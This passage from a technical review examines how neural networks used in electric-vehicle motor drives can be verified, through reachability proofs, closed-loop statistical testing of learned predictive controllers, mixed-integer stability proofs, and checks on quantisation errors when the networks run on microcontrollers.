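Reachability analysis calculates the set of outputs that a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Interval arithmetic is its crudest form, since it describes every set as a box. A star set keeps track of how the values depend on each other:

$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m, \qquad C\alpha \le d$$

The centre $c$ is the recorded input, each vector $v_i$ is a direction in which the input may change, and the linear inequalities limit the change in each direction.

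In the small network, the two input errors become $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The hidden values are $2.5 + 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ and $1.5 + 2\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. When the output layer subtracts the second from the first, $\alpha_1$ cancels, leaving $y = 1 + 2\alpha_2$. The star set therefore gives the exact output range, 0.8 to 1.2, which interval arithmetic did not.

The difficulty comes from neurons whose input can be either positive or negative within the set. An exact calculation splits the star in two at zero and follows both parts, so $n$ such neurons can produce up to $2^n$ stars. The faster alternative encloses both parts in one slightly larger star, which contains every possible output but also some that the network can't produce.

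Star sets suit motor sensors well. Suppose each of two current sensors has an unknown gain error and an unknown constant offset. The Clarke transform only multiplies by constants and adds, so four variables describe every disturbed version of a recording, even if the network reads a long window of samples. The 3-degree requirement is also easy to check, because it is linear in the two outputs. If $\hat s$ and $\hat c$ are the estimated sine and cosine and $\theta$ is the true angle, the estimate is within 3 degrees when

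$$|\hat s\cos\theta - \hat c\sin\theta| \le \tan 3^\circ\,(\hat c\cos\theta + \hat s\sin\theta)$$

This compares the estimate with the true angle, so it covers both the network's error on clean inputs and the effect of the disturbance.

### The battery-charge study

Pal and colleagues applied star sets to a convolutional network that estimates the state of charge of a lithium-ion cell. The network reads voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current over 30 time steps. Its training data came from a driving cycle at 25 °C, and its test data from −10 °C.

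The property to prove was that the estimate stays within 5 percent of the actual charge for every disturbance up to a given size. The disturbances affected either one input or all five, at either the last time step or all 30. The checks covered 100 consecutive steps of the test data and ran on a laptop-class processor. The table gives the share of steps for which the property was proved and the average calculation time.

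| Disturbance, relative to the mean | One input, last step | One input, all steps | Five inputs, last step | Five inputs, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% (0.7 s) | 100% (21 s) | 100% (0.8 s) | 100% (36 s) |
| 2.5% | 100% (0.7 s) | 100% (21 s) | 0% (0.8 s) | 0% (59 s) |
| 5% | 100% (0.7 s) | 100% (21 s) | 0% (0.9 s) | 0% (92 s) |

The limit lies somewhere between two widely spaced test sizes, which makes the drop from 100 percent to zero look dramatic. At a disturbance of 2.5 percent, 74 percent of the calculated output range was still within the tolerance on average, compared with 36 percent at a disturbance of 5 percent. If the range grew steadily and extended beyond the tolerance on both sides, it would have reached the limit at a disturbance of about 1.8 percent.

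A result of 0 percent also doesn't prove that the network fails. Pal and colleagues used the faster, enclosing kind of star set, so the network may never produce some of the outputs outside the tolerance. They would have needed an exact calculation or a counterexample to tell whether it fails.

Disturbing all 30 steps instead of only the last gave the same results, with overlap figures matching to two decimal places. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step has the most influence on the output. Such a close match suggests that the first 29 steps had almost none. If so, the battery results show little about how errors accumulate over time.

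Pal and colleagues' other network estimates the remaining life of a jet engine from 17 inputs, with a tolerance of 10 on either side of the true value. When they disturbed one input at the last step, only 13 of 100 steps passed, and the number stayed at 13 as the disturbance grew. The likely cause is poor accuracy, since they acknowledge that the network did not follow the true values well. They left out the case with all inputs disturbed at all steps because it took too much computation. To verify that the estimated life falls steadily, they fitted a straight line to the calculated bounds, but a falling line shows only a trend and doesn't prove that every estimate is lower than the one before.

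The run times are acceptable for work done during development, but checking every sample would take much longer. At 10,000 estimates a second, one second of motor data would take about two hours to check at 0.7 seconds per sample and almost eleven days at 92 seconds. Engineers would have to select samples, and the proofs would cover only their neighbourhoods. Pal and colleagues call their percentages a measure of global robustness, but in ISO/IEC terms each percentage summarises 100 local results.

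### What newer tools can do

Pal and colleagues based their study on NNV, a verification tool for neural networks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NNV now handles recurrent networks and can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property. It also offers a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to set bounds that hold with a stated probability. This method works on larger networks but doesn't provide the certainty of a proof.

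The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists CORA and JuliaReach among the established reachability packages that now support neural networks. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes recurrent networks inside a control loop, using sets that combine continuous and binary variables.

Long sequences are still difficult. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a zonotope, a simple kind of star set, is passed repeatedly through a network for up to 40 steps. The sampled states converged, but the calculated set became more than 100 times larger than the sampled one. A motor drive that makes 10,000 estimates a second completes 40 steps in four milliseconds. The paper's remedy is to train networks with a special structure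 that makes tight bounds easy to calculate, so a developer has to plan for verification before training starts.

### Can formal methods verify an opaque model?

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a paper from the Swedish research institute RISE, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write that most machine-learning models are opaque, so engineers can neither inspect them nor use formal methods to determine whether they meet their safety requirements. The researchers instead rely on testing and a simpler monitor. Their example is a battery-charge estimator, and Pal and colleagues had proved a numerical property for that kind of model two years earlier.

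The claim is too strong as a general statement. A person can't tell from a network's weights why it gives a certain answer, but a verification tool needs only the weights and the arithmetic that connects them. Size is the greater obstacle. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) don't expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems yet, but they have in mind systems such as transformers that predict the movements of other road users. A network that estimates one angle on a microcontroller is far smaller.

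The claim is more convincing if "safety requirements" means the requirements for the vehicle. Engineers first have to translate a requirement like "the battery must not overheat" into a statement about the network's inputs and outputs, such as a maximum error in the estimated charge, and the proof does not check their translation.

A proof can therefore be correct and still leave a motor unsafe. If the stated set contains only gain errors and offsets, the proof doesn't cover a late sample. If the hazard analysis never considered reversing, a proof for forward rotation remains valid even if the network gives wrong angles when the car reverses. The reference angle can also be wrong. If the encoder on the test bench was misaligned by 4 electrical degrees, a network trained on its readings could provably stay within 3 degrees of the recorded angle and still be up to 7 degrees away from the real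 one.

The proof also holds only for the exact weights it was made for. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model invalidates earlier proofs. So does any conversion that changes the numbers before the network goes onto a chip.

No published proof appears to cover a learned model in an automotive motor drive. The results for the rotor-position model come from sampled tests, and the closest published proof is the one for the battery cell. Still, motor networks look like good candidates for such a proof. The rotor-position model has four input signals and two outputs, and another MathWorks example uses a multi-layer perceptron, a plain type of feed-forward network that all the methods above can handle.

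Engineers could start with local proofs around recorded samples, where an encoder supplies the correct angle. A proof for the whole operating range would also have to cover unrecorded inputs, for which the correct angle would have to come from the motor equations. Any error in the equations' values for inductance or magnet flux would carry over into the proof.

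## How is a learned model validated inside the control loop?

Low error on recorded data does not ensure stable control, because a network's errors affect its later inputs on a running motor but not in a recording. If the rotor-position model returns an angle that is 2 degrees off, the controller applies its voltages along the wrong axes, which changes the currents and therefore the network's inputs in the next control cycle. This feedback can correct small errors or let them build up.

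### How feedback changes an error

A simplified model of the loop needs only one equation:

$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + n$$

Here $e_k$ is the angle error in cycle $k$, $n$ is the error the network would make on recorded inputs, and $g$ is the share of one cycle's error that feedback passes on to the next. If $g$ lies between −1 and 1, the error settles at $n/(1-g)$. For $n$ = 2 degrees:

| $g$ | Error in the closed loop |
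|---|---|
| −0.5 | Settles at 1.3 degrees |
| 0 | Stays at 2 degrees |
| 0.5 | Settles at 4 degrees |
| 0.9 | Settles at 20 degrees |
| 1.02 | Passes 90 degrees, where the torque vanishes, after 33 cycles |

At an illustrative 10,000 cycles a second, 33 cycles take 3.3 milliseconds. Replaying recordings measures $n$ but not $g$, which in a real drive varies with speed, load and the settings of the current controllers. Scholz and colleagues simulated the drive to set their 3-degree tolerance, but the bias and noise they added to the angle did not depend on the motor's behavior, so that simulation leaves $g$ unknown too.

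Feedback also determines which inputs the network receives. In *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021) trained networks to steer a simulated towing kite by imitating a slower controller. They trained some networks on randomly chosen states of the kite and others on states from flights under that controller, then tested both groups on new data of each kind.

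| Training data | Mean squared error on random states | Mean squared error on flights |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 0.0048 | 0.1642 |
| Flights | 0.2105 | 0.0087 |

Testing the first group of networks only on random states would have underestimated their error in flight by a factor of 34. Karg and colleagues prefer to train on flights because the kite normally stays close to such paths. But if a disturbance pushes it far enough away, the network's error can be more than 20 times as large. Whether this happens often enough to matter depends on the whole control loop, so they tested the networks by having them control the simulated kite.

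### From simulation to a motor bench

Engineers usually start with a pure simulation, in which software models of the motor, inverter and sensors respond to the learned model's output. Simulation costs little and puts no hardware at risk, so they can run thousands of drives with different loads, temperatures and motor parameters. It can reveal instability, slow recovery after a load step, and combinations of speed and torque that the learned model handles badly, but not problems caused by effects missing from the simulation's equations.

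In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real control unit runs its real software while a fast computer simulates the motor and exchanges electrical signals with it. This can reveal late calculations, wrongly scaled signals and coarse analogue-to-digital conversion. Engineers can also simulate faults, such as a short circuit in a winding, that would destroy a real motor. However, the motor is still simulated, so the test doesn't reveal a wrong inductance in its equations. The test also runs in real time, so 10,000 one-minute drives take a week of continuous operation.

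On a motor bench, the real motor and inverter work against a second machine that supplies the load. The bench adds real inverter losses, magnetic saturation, vibration and heating. A cautious test of a rotor-position model begins with the controller using the encoder's angle while the network runs alongside. The network then takes over at light load, while the encoder keeps measuring the true angle and an independent limit cuts the current if the error grows too large. Few developers can do thousands of bench runs on many motors, so they use the bench mainly to check the simulation. If the results differ, engineers have to correct the simulation and repeat the earlier simulation runs.

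### Networks that imitate predictive control

Some of the most rigorous closed-loop tests concern networks that imitate model predictive control. A predictive controller contains a model of the system it controls. In every cycle, it calculates how the system would develop over the next $N$ steps under different sequences of commands, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \Big( \|x_i - x_{\text{ref}}\|_Q^2 + \|u_i\|_R^2 \Big) \quad \text{with} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)$$

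For a motor, $x_i$ would be the predicted currents, $x_{\text{ref}}$ their targets and $u_i$ the voltages, while $Q$ and $R$ would weight the current-error and voltage terms. The controller considers only voltage sequences that stay within the current and voltage limits. It applies the first command of the best sequence, measures again and repeats the calculation.

That calculation is often too slow for the hardware, so developers solve the problem in advance for many states and train a network to return the same first command. This simplifies validation because the original controller supplies a reference answer for every state, whereas a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference.

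Abu-Ali and colleagues (2022) studied long-horizon predictive control for synchronous motors. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* (Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) cites that work as a successful real-world application of a learned predictive controller. It gives no test conditions or results with the citation, so the citation is little more than evidence that the approach has been tried on hardware.

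Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, from the University of Stuttgart and the car supplier Bosch, also point out a problem with imitation. In a nonlinear system, the best command can jump when the state changes only slightly, for example where two different manoeuvres have the same cost. A typical neural network is continuous, so it outputs something in between and makes a systematic error near the jump. They instead train the network on the lowest achievable cost, which they prove has no jumps under their conditions, and derive the command from it. The control unit must still solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle.

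### Testing whole runs

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) choose a largest permitted error $\eta$ for the learned model's imitation of the original controller. They design the original controller so that the system stays stable and within its limits even if every command is off by up to $\eta$. To gain this margin, the controller plans with narrower limits than the real ones, and narrows them further for later steps because the effects of errors accumulate.

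Hertneck and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two states, in which the controller sets the flow of coolant. The permitted error was about 0.26 percent of the range of flows. By their formula, even this error narrows the limits by about 27 percent at the end of the 180-step plan. With an earlier method of designing the margin, the permitted error would have been at most $10^{-41}$, which they say makes learning intractable.

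The network then controls the simulated reactor from a random starting state, while the original controller's command is also calculated at every step. The run passes only if the two commands never differ by more than $\eta$ before the reactor reaches a region around its target, where a simple controller with known guarantees can take over. By design, every run that passes is stable and within its limits.

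A criterion for whole runs is much stricter than one for single samples. If each of 400 steps had an independent 0.01 percent chance of exceeding the tolerance, about 4 percent of runs would fail.

Hoeffding's inequality converts the share of passing runs into a guarantee. Suppose a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ independent runs passes. With a confidence of at least $1-\delta$, the true probability $\mu$ that a run passes is

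$$\mu \ \ge\ \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}$$

For example, suppose 9,700 of 10,000 runs pass and the required confidence is 99.9 percent, so $\delta$ is 0.001. The logarithm of 2,000 is 7.60, and dividing it by 20,000 gives 0.00038. The square root is 0.0195, a margin of 1.95 percentage points, so at least 95 percent of runs would pass in the long run. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

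For the reactor, 99.87 percent of 34,980 runs passed. This gives 99 percent confidence that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99 percent of random starting states.

The confidence is slightly overstated because the formula assumes that engineers fix the number of runs in advance. In the published procedure, they add runs until the bound is good enough, and each check is another chance to pass by luck. Engineers can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of planned checks. This changes the bound only slightly because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm.

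Hoeffding's inequality also needs more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Karg and colleagues use a rule that counts failures. To show that at most a share $\epsilon$ of runs fails, while allowing $r$ failures in the test and comparing $M$ controllers, it is enough to make

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(r + \ln\frac{M}{\delta} + \sqrt{2r\,\ln\frac{M}{\delta}}\right)$$

runs. They wanted a failure rate of at most 2 percent with a confidence of 99.9999 percent, compared four controllers and allowed three failures, which gives 1,388 runs. Hoeffding's inequality would support a pass rate of only about 92 percent from the same runs. For the reactor, the counting rule would have needed about 1,300 runs with at most three failures, instead of 34,980.

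The four kite controllers differed in how far above the minimum height of 100 metres they aimed to stay.

| Safety margin | Passing runs out of 1,388 | Average pull on the tether |
|---|---|---|
| None | 660 | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 1,385 | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 222.2 kN |

Without a margin above the minimum height, more than half the runs failed, because the kite pulls hardest close to that height and any error takes it below. A margin of 4 metres was enough to meet the guarantee and reduced the pull by 1.5 percent. A motor controller would face the same trade-off between margin and performance near its current limit.

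### What counts as an independent run

Karg and colleagues count each 60-second run of the kite, which contained 400 control steps, as one sample. Each run uses a single random draw of the starting state, the kite's properties, the wind and the measurement noise over the whole minute. Steps within a run are not independent, because they share that draw and each state depends on the one before.

Counting steps as runs makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. Suppose an engineer makes 25 runs of 400 steps and finds that 97 percent of the 10,000 steps are within tolerance. Treating the steps as independent samples gives the 95 percent lower bound from the example above. With the correct sample size of 25, the margin grows to 39 percentage points and the bound falls to 58 percent.

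Each simulation run for the rotor-position model should use newly sampled motor parameters, sensor errors, temperatures and load changes. The simulated controller should use the network's angle estimate throughout, and the run should pass only if the angle error and torque stay within their limits.

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution from which the engineer draws the runs. Hertneck and colleagues chose starting states uniformly, but a car spends more time in some operating states than in others. If the 1 percent of failing states includes pulling away uphill with a cold battery, some drivers will encounter it every morning. Karg and colleagues tested their chosen kite controller with three other distributions, two of which went beyond its design range, and at least 1,385 of 1,388 runs still passed. They still state that the guarantee is valid only if the assumed distribution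 is correct.

A 99 percent pass rate is low for a vehicle. If each run represents one minute of driving, up to 0.6 runs per hour could fail, although a failed run means only that the network exceeded its tolerance, not necessarily that the motor ran incorrectly. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million per run takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure. Those runs would take almost nine years in real time, so only faster-than-real-time simulation can supply this evidence.

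### A motor-driven example: the impact wrench

In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), Benazet, Ricca and colleagues from ETH Zurich and the toolmaker Hilti applied this kind of test to an impact wrench and then tried the network on hardware. The wrench's motor winds a spring-loaded hammer that strikes an anvil up to 40 times a second. The controller sets the motor's torque 1,000 times a second so that the hammer strikes squarely and does not rebound to the end of its travel.

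The original predictive controller needed an average of 116 milliseconds per command, even on a desktop processor, when only 1 millisecond was available. Benazet and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 50 neurons on 1.5 million of the controller's solutions. The network took an average of 0.24 milliseconds on the same processor, but its slowest calculation took 1.64 milliseconds and would have missed a cycle.

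The validation used 35,000 simulated runs. A run passed only if, at every step, the network's outputs differed from the original controller's by no more than 2 percent of the output range. The pass rate was 97.99 percent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 97.1 percent on the true pass rate with 99 percent confidence, just above the required 97 percent.

This bound covers only how closely the network imitates the original controller. That controller was not designed with a margin for a 2 percent error, so a passing run is not automatically safe, unlike in the reactor case. The paper doesn't report how large the error became in the roughly 700 failing runs. In a separate simulation of 40 consecutive impacts, the network kept the hammer within its travel, while a conventional speed controller repeatedly let it exceed that range.

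In the published test-bench recording, a conventional speed controller ran the wrench until the network took over for the last second. The angle between hammer and spindle at impact then became much steadier, but it settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the target 0.2. Benazet and colleagues attribute the offset to a probable mismatch between the simulation and the real tool. The 35,000 simulated runs could not have revealed such a mismatch, because they used the same equations as the controller that the network imitates.

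The hammer stayed within its travel on the bench, but it had also done so under the old controller because the resistance was moderate. The bench run therefore did not test whether the new controller could keep the hammer within that limit when a poor controller would not. A carmaker would have to choose bench conditions in which a poor controller is likely to fail.

### Stability proofs by mixed-integer programming

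For some systems, a solver can check every state instead of a random selection. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off. For a neuron with input $v$ between $l$ and $h$, where $l$ is negative and $h$ positive, they describe the output $z$ with a variable $\beta$ that must be 0 or 1:

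$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z \le v - l(1-\beta), \qquad z \le h\beta$$

These inequalities force $z = v$ when $\beta$ is 1 and $z = 0$ when $\beta$ is 0. A predictive controller for a linear system with quadratic costs can be written in the same form, with a 0-or-1 variable for each limit. A solver then searches for the state in which the network and the controller differ most. This largest difference can be compared directly with the error that the controller can tolerate, unlike a bound on the network alone.

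Schwan and colleagues applied the method to a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes a direct voltage by rapid switching. The converter has two states, current and voltage, and one command, the fraction of each cycle that the switch is on. They designed a predictive controller that tolerates command errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The network's command differed from the controller's by at most 0.073 across the permitted region, so the network keeps the modelled converter within its limits and brings it close to its target.

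Schwan and colleagues also verified a network that imitates an ordinary predictive controller without such a margin. Its worst error was 0.24, so it needed a different proof, based on a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. The solver found no state in which it failed to fall. However, they called the region in which they could guarantee that the converter settles "very conservative".

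Only this second network was run on hardware. A cheap microcontroller calculated its command 10,000 times a second, which is a realistic rate for a motor drive. In a start-up test, the prototype converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds without exceeding its limits. This test does not check the 0.073 result, which came from the other network.

The solving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Schwan and colleagues still consider their method competitive, and write that Hertneck and colleagues needed roughly 500 hours to verify a problem of similar size. That comparison is unfair to the statistical method, because the 500 hours cover the whole procedure, including computing 1.6 million training examples. At the reported average of 0.71 seconds per solution, computing them one after another would take about 316 hours. The counting rule would also have shortened the validation.

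### A guarantee from closely spaced training data

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, aim for a guarantee without random test runs and without restricting the system to linear equations. As in the reactor study, the original controller tolerates a command error of up to $\epsilon$. The network matches it to within $\epsilon_D$ at every training point. Between training points, both commands can change only as fast as their Lipschitz constants, $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$, allow. The error therefore stays below $\epsilon$ if every state lies within a distance

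$$d = \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}}$$

of a training point. Their example is a simulated reactor with four states. With $\epsilon$ = 0.05, $\epsilon_D$ = 0.01 and Lipschitz constants of 3.15 and 3.5, the distance is 0.006, and covering the permitted region took 6.4 million training points. This is about 50 points per dimension, so a fifth state would raise the number to roughly 320 million. A motor controller that depends on two currents, two current targets, speed and battery voltage already has six inputs.

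The network stayed within all limits in 100 simulated runs. Its largest error was 0.00086, about one-sixtieth of the maximum allowed under the guarantee. Alsmeier and colleagues report no hardware test.

The guarantee is weaker than "certified" implies. Alsmeier and colleagues constrained the network's Lipschitz constant during training and can calculate a true upper bound for it, but they only estimated the original controller's constant. They did so from small changes at 10,000 sampled states, which can miss the state where the controller's output changes fastest. Because training matched the data better than required, the formula shows that the bound would still hold if the controller's true constant were up to about 45 percent higher than the estimate. The guarantee also requires the nearest training point to lie in the same smooth region of the controller's behaviour, and they acknowledge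 that close spacing alone does not ensure this.

### The assumptions behind each guarantee

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | A chosen share of random starts leads to stable operation, with a chosen confidence | The equations are correct apart from a bounded command error, the system can recover from small deviations, and test runs are independent and follow the distribution met in use |
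| Schwan and colleagues | The network is stable throughout a region | The system is linear and its equations are correct, the limits have straight edges, and the network consists of piecewise linear parts |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | The network stays stable and within limits, except in cases with zero probability | The equations are smooth, other disturbances are bounded, the Lipschitz constants are correct, and a suitable training point lies near every state |

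All three methods depend on equations for the system, and a motor's equations are only approximately known. The current equations of a permanent-magnet motor contain products of speed and current, so they are linear only at constant speed. A mixed-integer proof for 3000 revolutions per minute therefore does not cover 6000. Engineers would have to divide the speed range into narrow bands and allow for the variation within each.

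Errors outside the network also count against the controller's tolerance. If the inverter's output voltage is off by 1.5 percent and the controller tolerates 2 percent, only 0.5 percent remains for the network. Changes in magnet flux and inductance need their own allowance, which narrows the planning limits further and reduces the available torque. Engineers can measure these deviations on the bench before they set the tolerance.

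## Does the result still hold on the vehicle's microcontroller?

Engineers train and test the network on a desktop computer, then software tools convert it to run on the car's microcontroller. The converted network usually uses less precise numbers, and each conversion step can change the network's outputs. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, therefore emphasises meeting safety goals on the hardware that will run the model.

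### From trained network to machine code

For the rotor-position model, Scholz and colleagues divide the conversion into four steps, each with its own error.

| Step | What the tools do | How the answers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Translate the network from a training framework such as TensorFlow, or from the exchange format ONNX | The tool may simplify the network's structure or alter a layer |
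| Quantisation | Replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones | Rounding affects the weights and the values passed between layers |
| Optimisation | Remove parts that the finished network does not need | The answers stay the same if the parts really had no effect |
| Code generation | Produce code for the chip from templates and libraries | Library functions may be approximations |

The white paper's examples of optimisation should be harmless, because they remove dropout layers, which act only during training, and scaling layers that multiply by 1. Other optimisations change the network itself. *OpTC* (2024) describes a toolchain for microcontrollers that includes pruning, which deletes whole neurons so that the chip has less to calculate. After pruning, engineers should repeat the accuracy tests on complete drives.

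Scholz and colleagues require that the four errors together stay within 1 degree:

$$E_{\text{Imp}} + E_{\text{Quant}} + E_{\text{Opt}} + E_{\text{Code}} \le 1^\circ$$

Adding the errors is cautious, but the sum is a safe limit only if each term is a true maximum. If each of the four steps changes the angle by at most 0.25 degrees, the total reaches 1 degree only when all four errors are at their maximum on the same estimate and in the same direction. Four independent random errors with a typical size of 0.25 degrees would typically combine to 0.5 degrees.

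The evidence also leaves out the error term for code generation. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that code generation can introduce errors, but they assume that the generated code works correctly. They don't state whether the 1 degree is part of the 3-degree tolerance for the rotor angle or added to it. If it is part of the tolerance, the original network has only 2 degrees left, and perturbation tests on that network should have used this stricter limit.

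### Does the conversion stay within 1 degree?

Rotating the vector formed by the network's sine and cosine outputs by 1 degree moves its tip by about 0.017. Scholz and colleagues use this figure as the largest permitted vector error. They also limit the mean squared error to 0.005, which does not match the vector error limit.

| | Squared error | Vector error | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 1 degree | 0.0003 | 0.017 | 1 degree |
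| Published limit on the mean squared error | 0.005 | 0.071 | about 4 degrees |
| Measured result | 0.0000029 | 0.0017 | about 0.1 degrees |

The published limit of 0.005 is about 16 times too loose. A conversion could meet it with a typical error of 4 degrees, which is more than the tolerance for the whole estimate. If Scholz and colleagues averaged the squared errors of sine and cosine separately, the limit is even looser and the measured error is about 0.14 degrees. The measured result easily satisfies either limit, so the mistake does no harm here, but another developer who copied the published limit could approve a bad conversion.

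More than 95 percent of the errors lay between −0.005 and 0.005. If both outputs are off by 0.005, the angle changes by at most 0.4 degrees. The measured mean squared error also implies that no more than about 1 percent of the remaining samples can be off by more than 1 degree.

Neither figure rules out a rare, very large error. The mean squared error could still be 0.0000029 if one estimate in 1.4 million pointed in exactly the opposite direction. At an illustrative 10,000 estimates a second, this would happen about every two minutes. Ordinary rounding is very unlikely to cause such an error, but a number that overflows its storage can. A conversion report should therefore include the largest error found.

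On clean inputs, conversion probably adds little error compared with the network itself. In MathWorks' rotor-position example for the same chip family, the training log ends with a root mean square error of 0.022, about 13 times the conversion error in the white paper. The comparison is rough because the two networks are different.

### What 9 to 14 fractional bits mean

A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, describe the conversion of a number $x$ with two settings, the total number of bits $Q$ and the number of fractional bits $F$. For signed numbers,

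$$\hat x = \operatorname{clamp}\big(\operatorname{round}(2^F x),\ -2^{Q-1},\ 2^{Q-1}-1\big), \qquad \tilde x = \frac{\hat x}{2^F}$$

The chip stores the integer $\hat x$, which represents the value $\tilde x$. The clamp function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. More fractional bits give finer steps but a smaller range.

Scholz and colleagues used 9 to 14 fractional bits for the network's layers and the data passed between them. They do not give the total number of bits, so the ranges below assume 16.

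| Fractional bits | Step size | Largest rounding error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.00195 | 0.00098 | −64 to almost 64 |
| 14 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | −2 to almost 2 |

Rounding the sine and cosine to 9 fractional bits can change the angle by up to 0.08 degrees, which is well within the budget. Rounding affects small input signals more. If a developer scales a traction motor's currents so that 300 amperes becomes 1, the current arrow at 10 amperes is only 0.033 units long, and rounding its two components to 9 fractional bits can turn it by up to 2.4 degrees. With 14 bits, the largest change is 0.07 degrees. A test at light load on a small motor does not show whether the result holds for a traction motor, whose currents vary over a much wider range.

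Texas Instruments (2026), which makes competing microcontrollers, warns that quantising an already trained network can significantly reduce its accuracy. It considers this method particularly difficult for regression tasks, such as its example network, which calculates a sine. The alternative is quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the network can adapt to it. The rotor-position model also outputs a sine, and the number of bits probably contributed a lot to its good result. With 7 fractional bits, rounding the two outputs could by itself cause an error of almost a third of the 1-degree budget.

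Software can choose the number of bits for each layer. In *CEG4N* (2022), an optimiser proposes the fewest bits that seem sufficient, and a verifier searches for an input on which the original and quantised networks are not equivalent. If the verifier finds one, the optimiser must account for that input in its next proposal. The procedure fails if the verifier still finds a counterexample at the largest permitted number of bits.

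### Disturbed inputs after conversion

Scholz and colleagues compared the two versions only under nominal conditions, and advise keeping extra margin for noise, gain errors and conditions they did not model. One reason for this caution, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that quantisation does not necessarily preserve a network's robustness and can amplify a disturbance in the input.

The small network from the discussion of proofs shows how. Its hidden values are $h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2)$, and its output is $h_1 - h_2$. While both neurons are active, $x_1$ cancels, so errors in $x_1$ don't affect the original network's output. Suppose the chip stores the hidden values in 16 bits with 14 fractional bits, so they can't reach 2.

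| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ before clamping | $h_2$ | Original output | Converted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Comparing the two networks on clean data, with $x_1$ near 0.7, reveals no problem. A disturbance of 0.3 halves the converted network's output but has no effect on the original's. The error is larger if the code lets out-of-range numbers wrap around instead of clamping them. The 2.5 becomes −1.5, the neuron turns that into zero, and the network's output is −1.5 instead of 1.

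Engineers can rule out such overflows with a short calculation. A neuron's total input can't exceed the sum of its absolute weights times the largest value it receives, plus the size of its constant term. If the absolute weights add up to 6, the inputs stay below 1 and there is no constant term, the result stays below 6. It then fits into 16 bits with 12 fractional bits, which cover −8 to 8. An offset of 0.667 on every input, the upper end of the white paper's robustness domain for bias, raises the limit to 10, so the developer has to give up one fractional bit. The running total inside each neuron needs the same check because the product of two 16-bit numbers can take up almost all of a 32-bit register.

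The most direct safeguard is to repeat all the perturbation tests on the converted model. This doesn't require the chip. On the AURIX TC4x, the network runs on the parallel processing unit. MIPS (2026), which supplies the development tools for that unit, says the compiler can produce a standalone fixed-point model to compare with the floating-point original.

### An upper limit on the conversion error

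Engineers can extend a proof about the original network to the converted one by also proving a limit on how much conversion changes the output. If the original stays within 2 degrees of the true angle for a given set of inputs, and conversion changes its estimate by at most 0.5 degrees on those inputs, the converted network stays within 2.5 degrees. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines this limit as an upper bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs over the whole input set.

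According to a formula in *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025), such a bound grows with the size of the inputs and with how much each later layer can amplify a rounding error in one layer's weights.

Zhang and colleagues' tool also accounts for rounding in the values between layers. It bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer and, if the bound is too loose, uses an exact solver. In their small example with 4-bit numbers, the largest error was 0.067, compared with 0.044 when they quantised only the weights, so an analysis of the weights alone would have missed a third of the error. They tested the tool on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons. One configuration in MathWorks' rotor-position example has 216 neurons in six layers of 36, so networks of this kind look small enough for the method.

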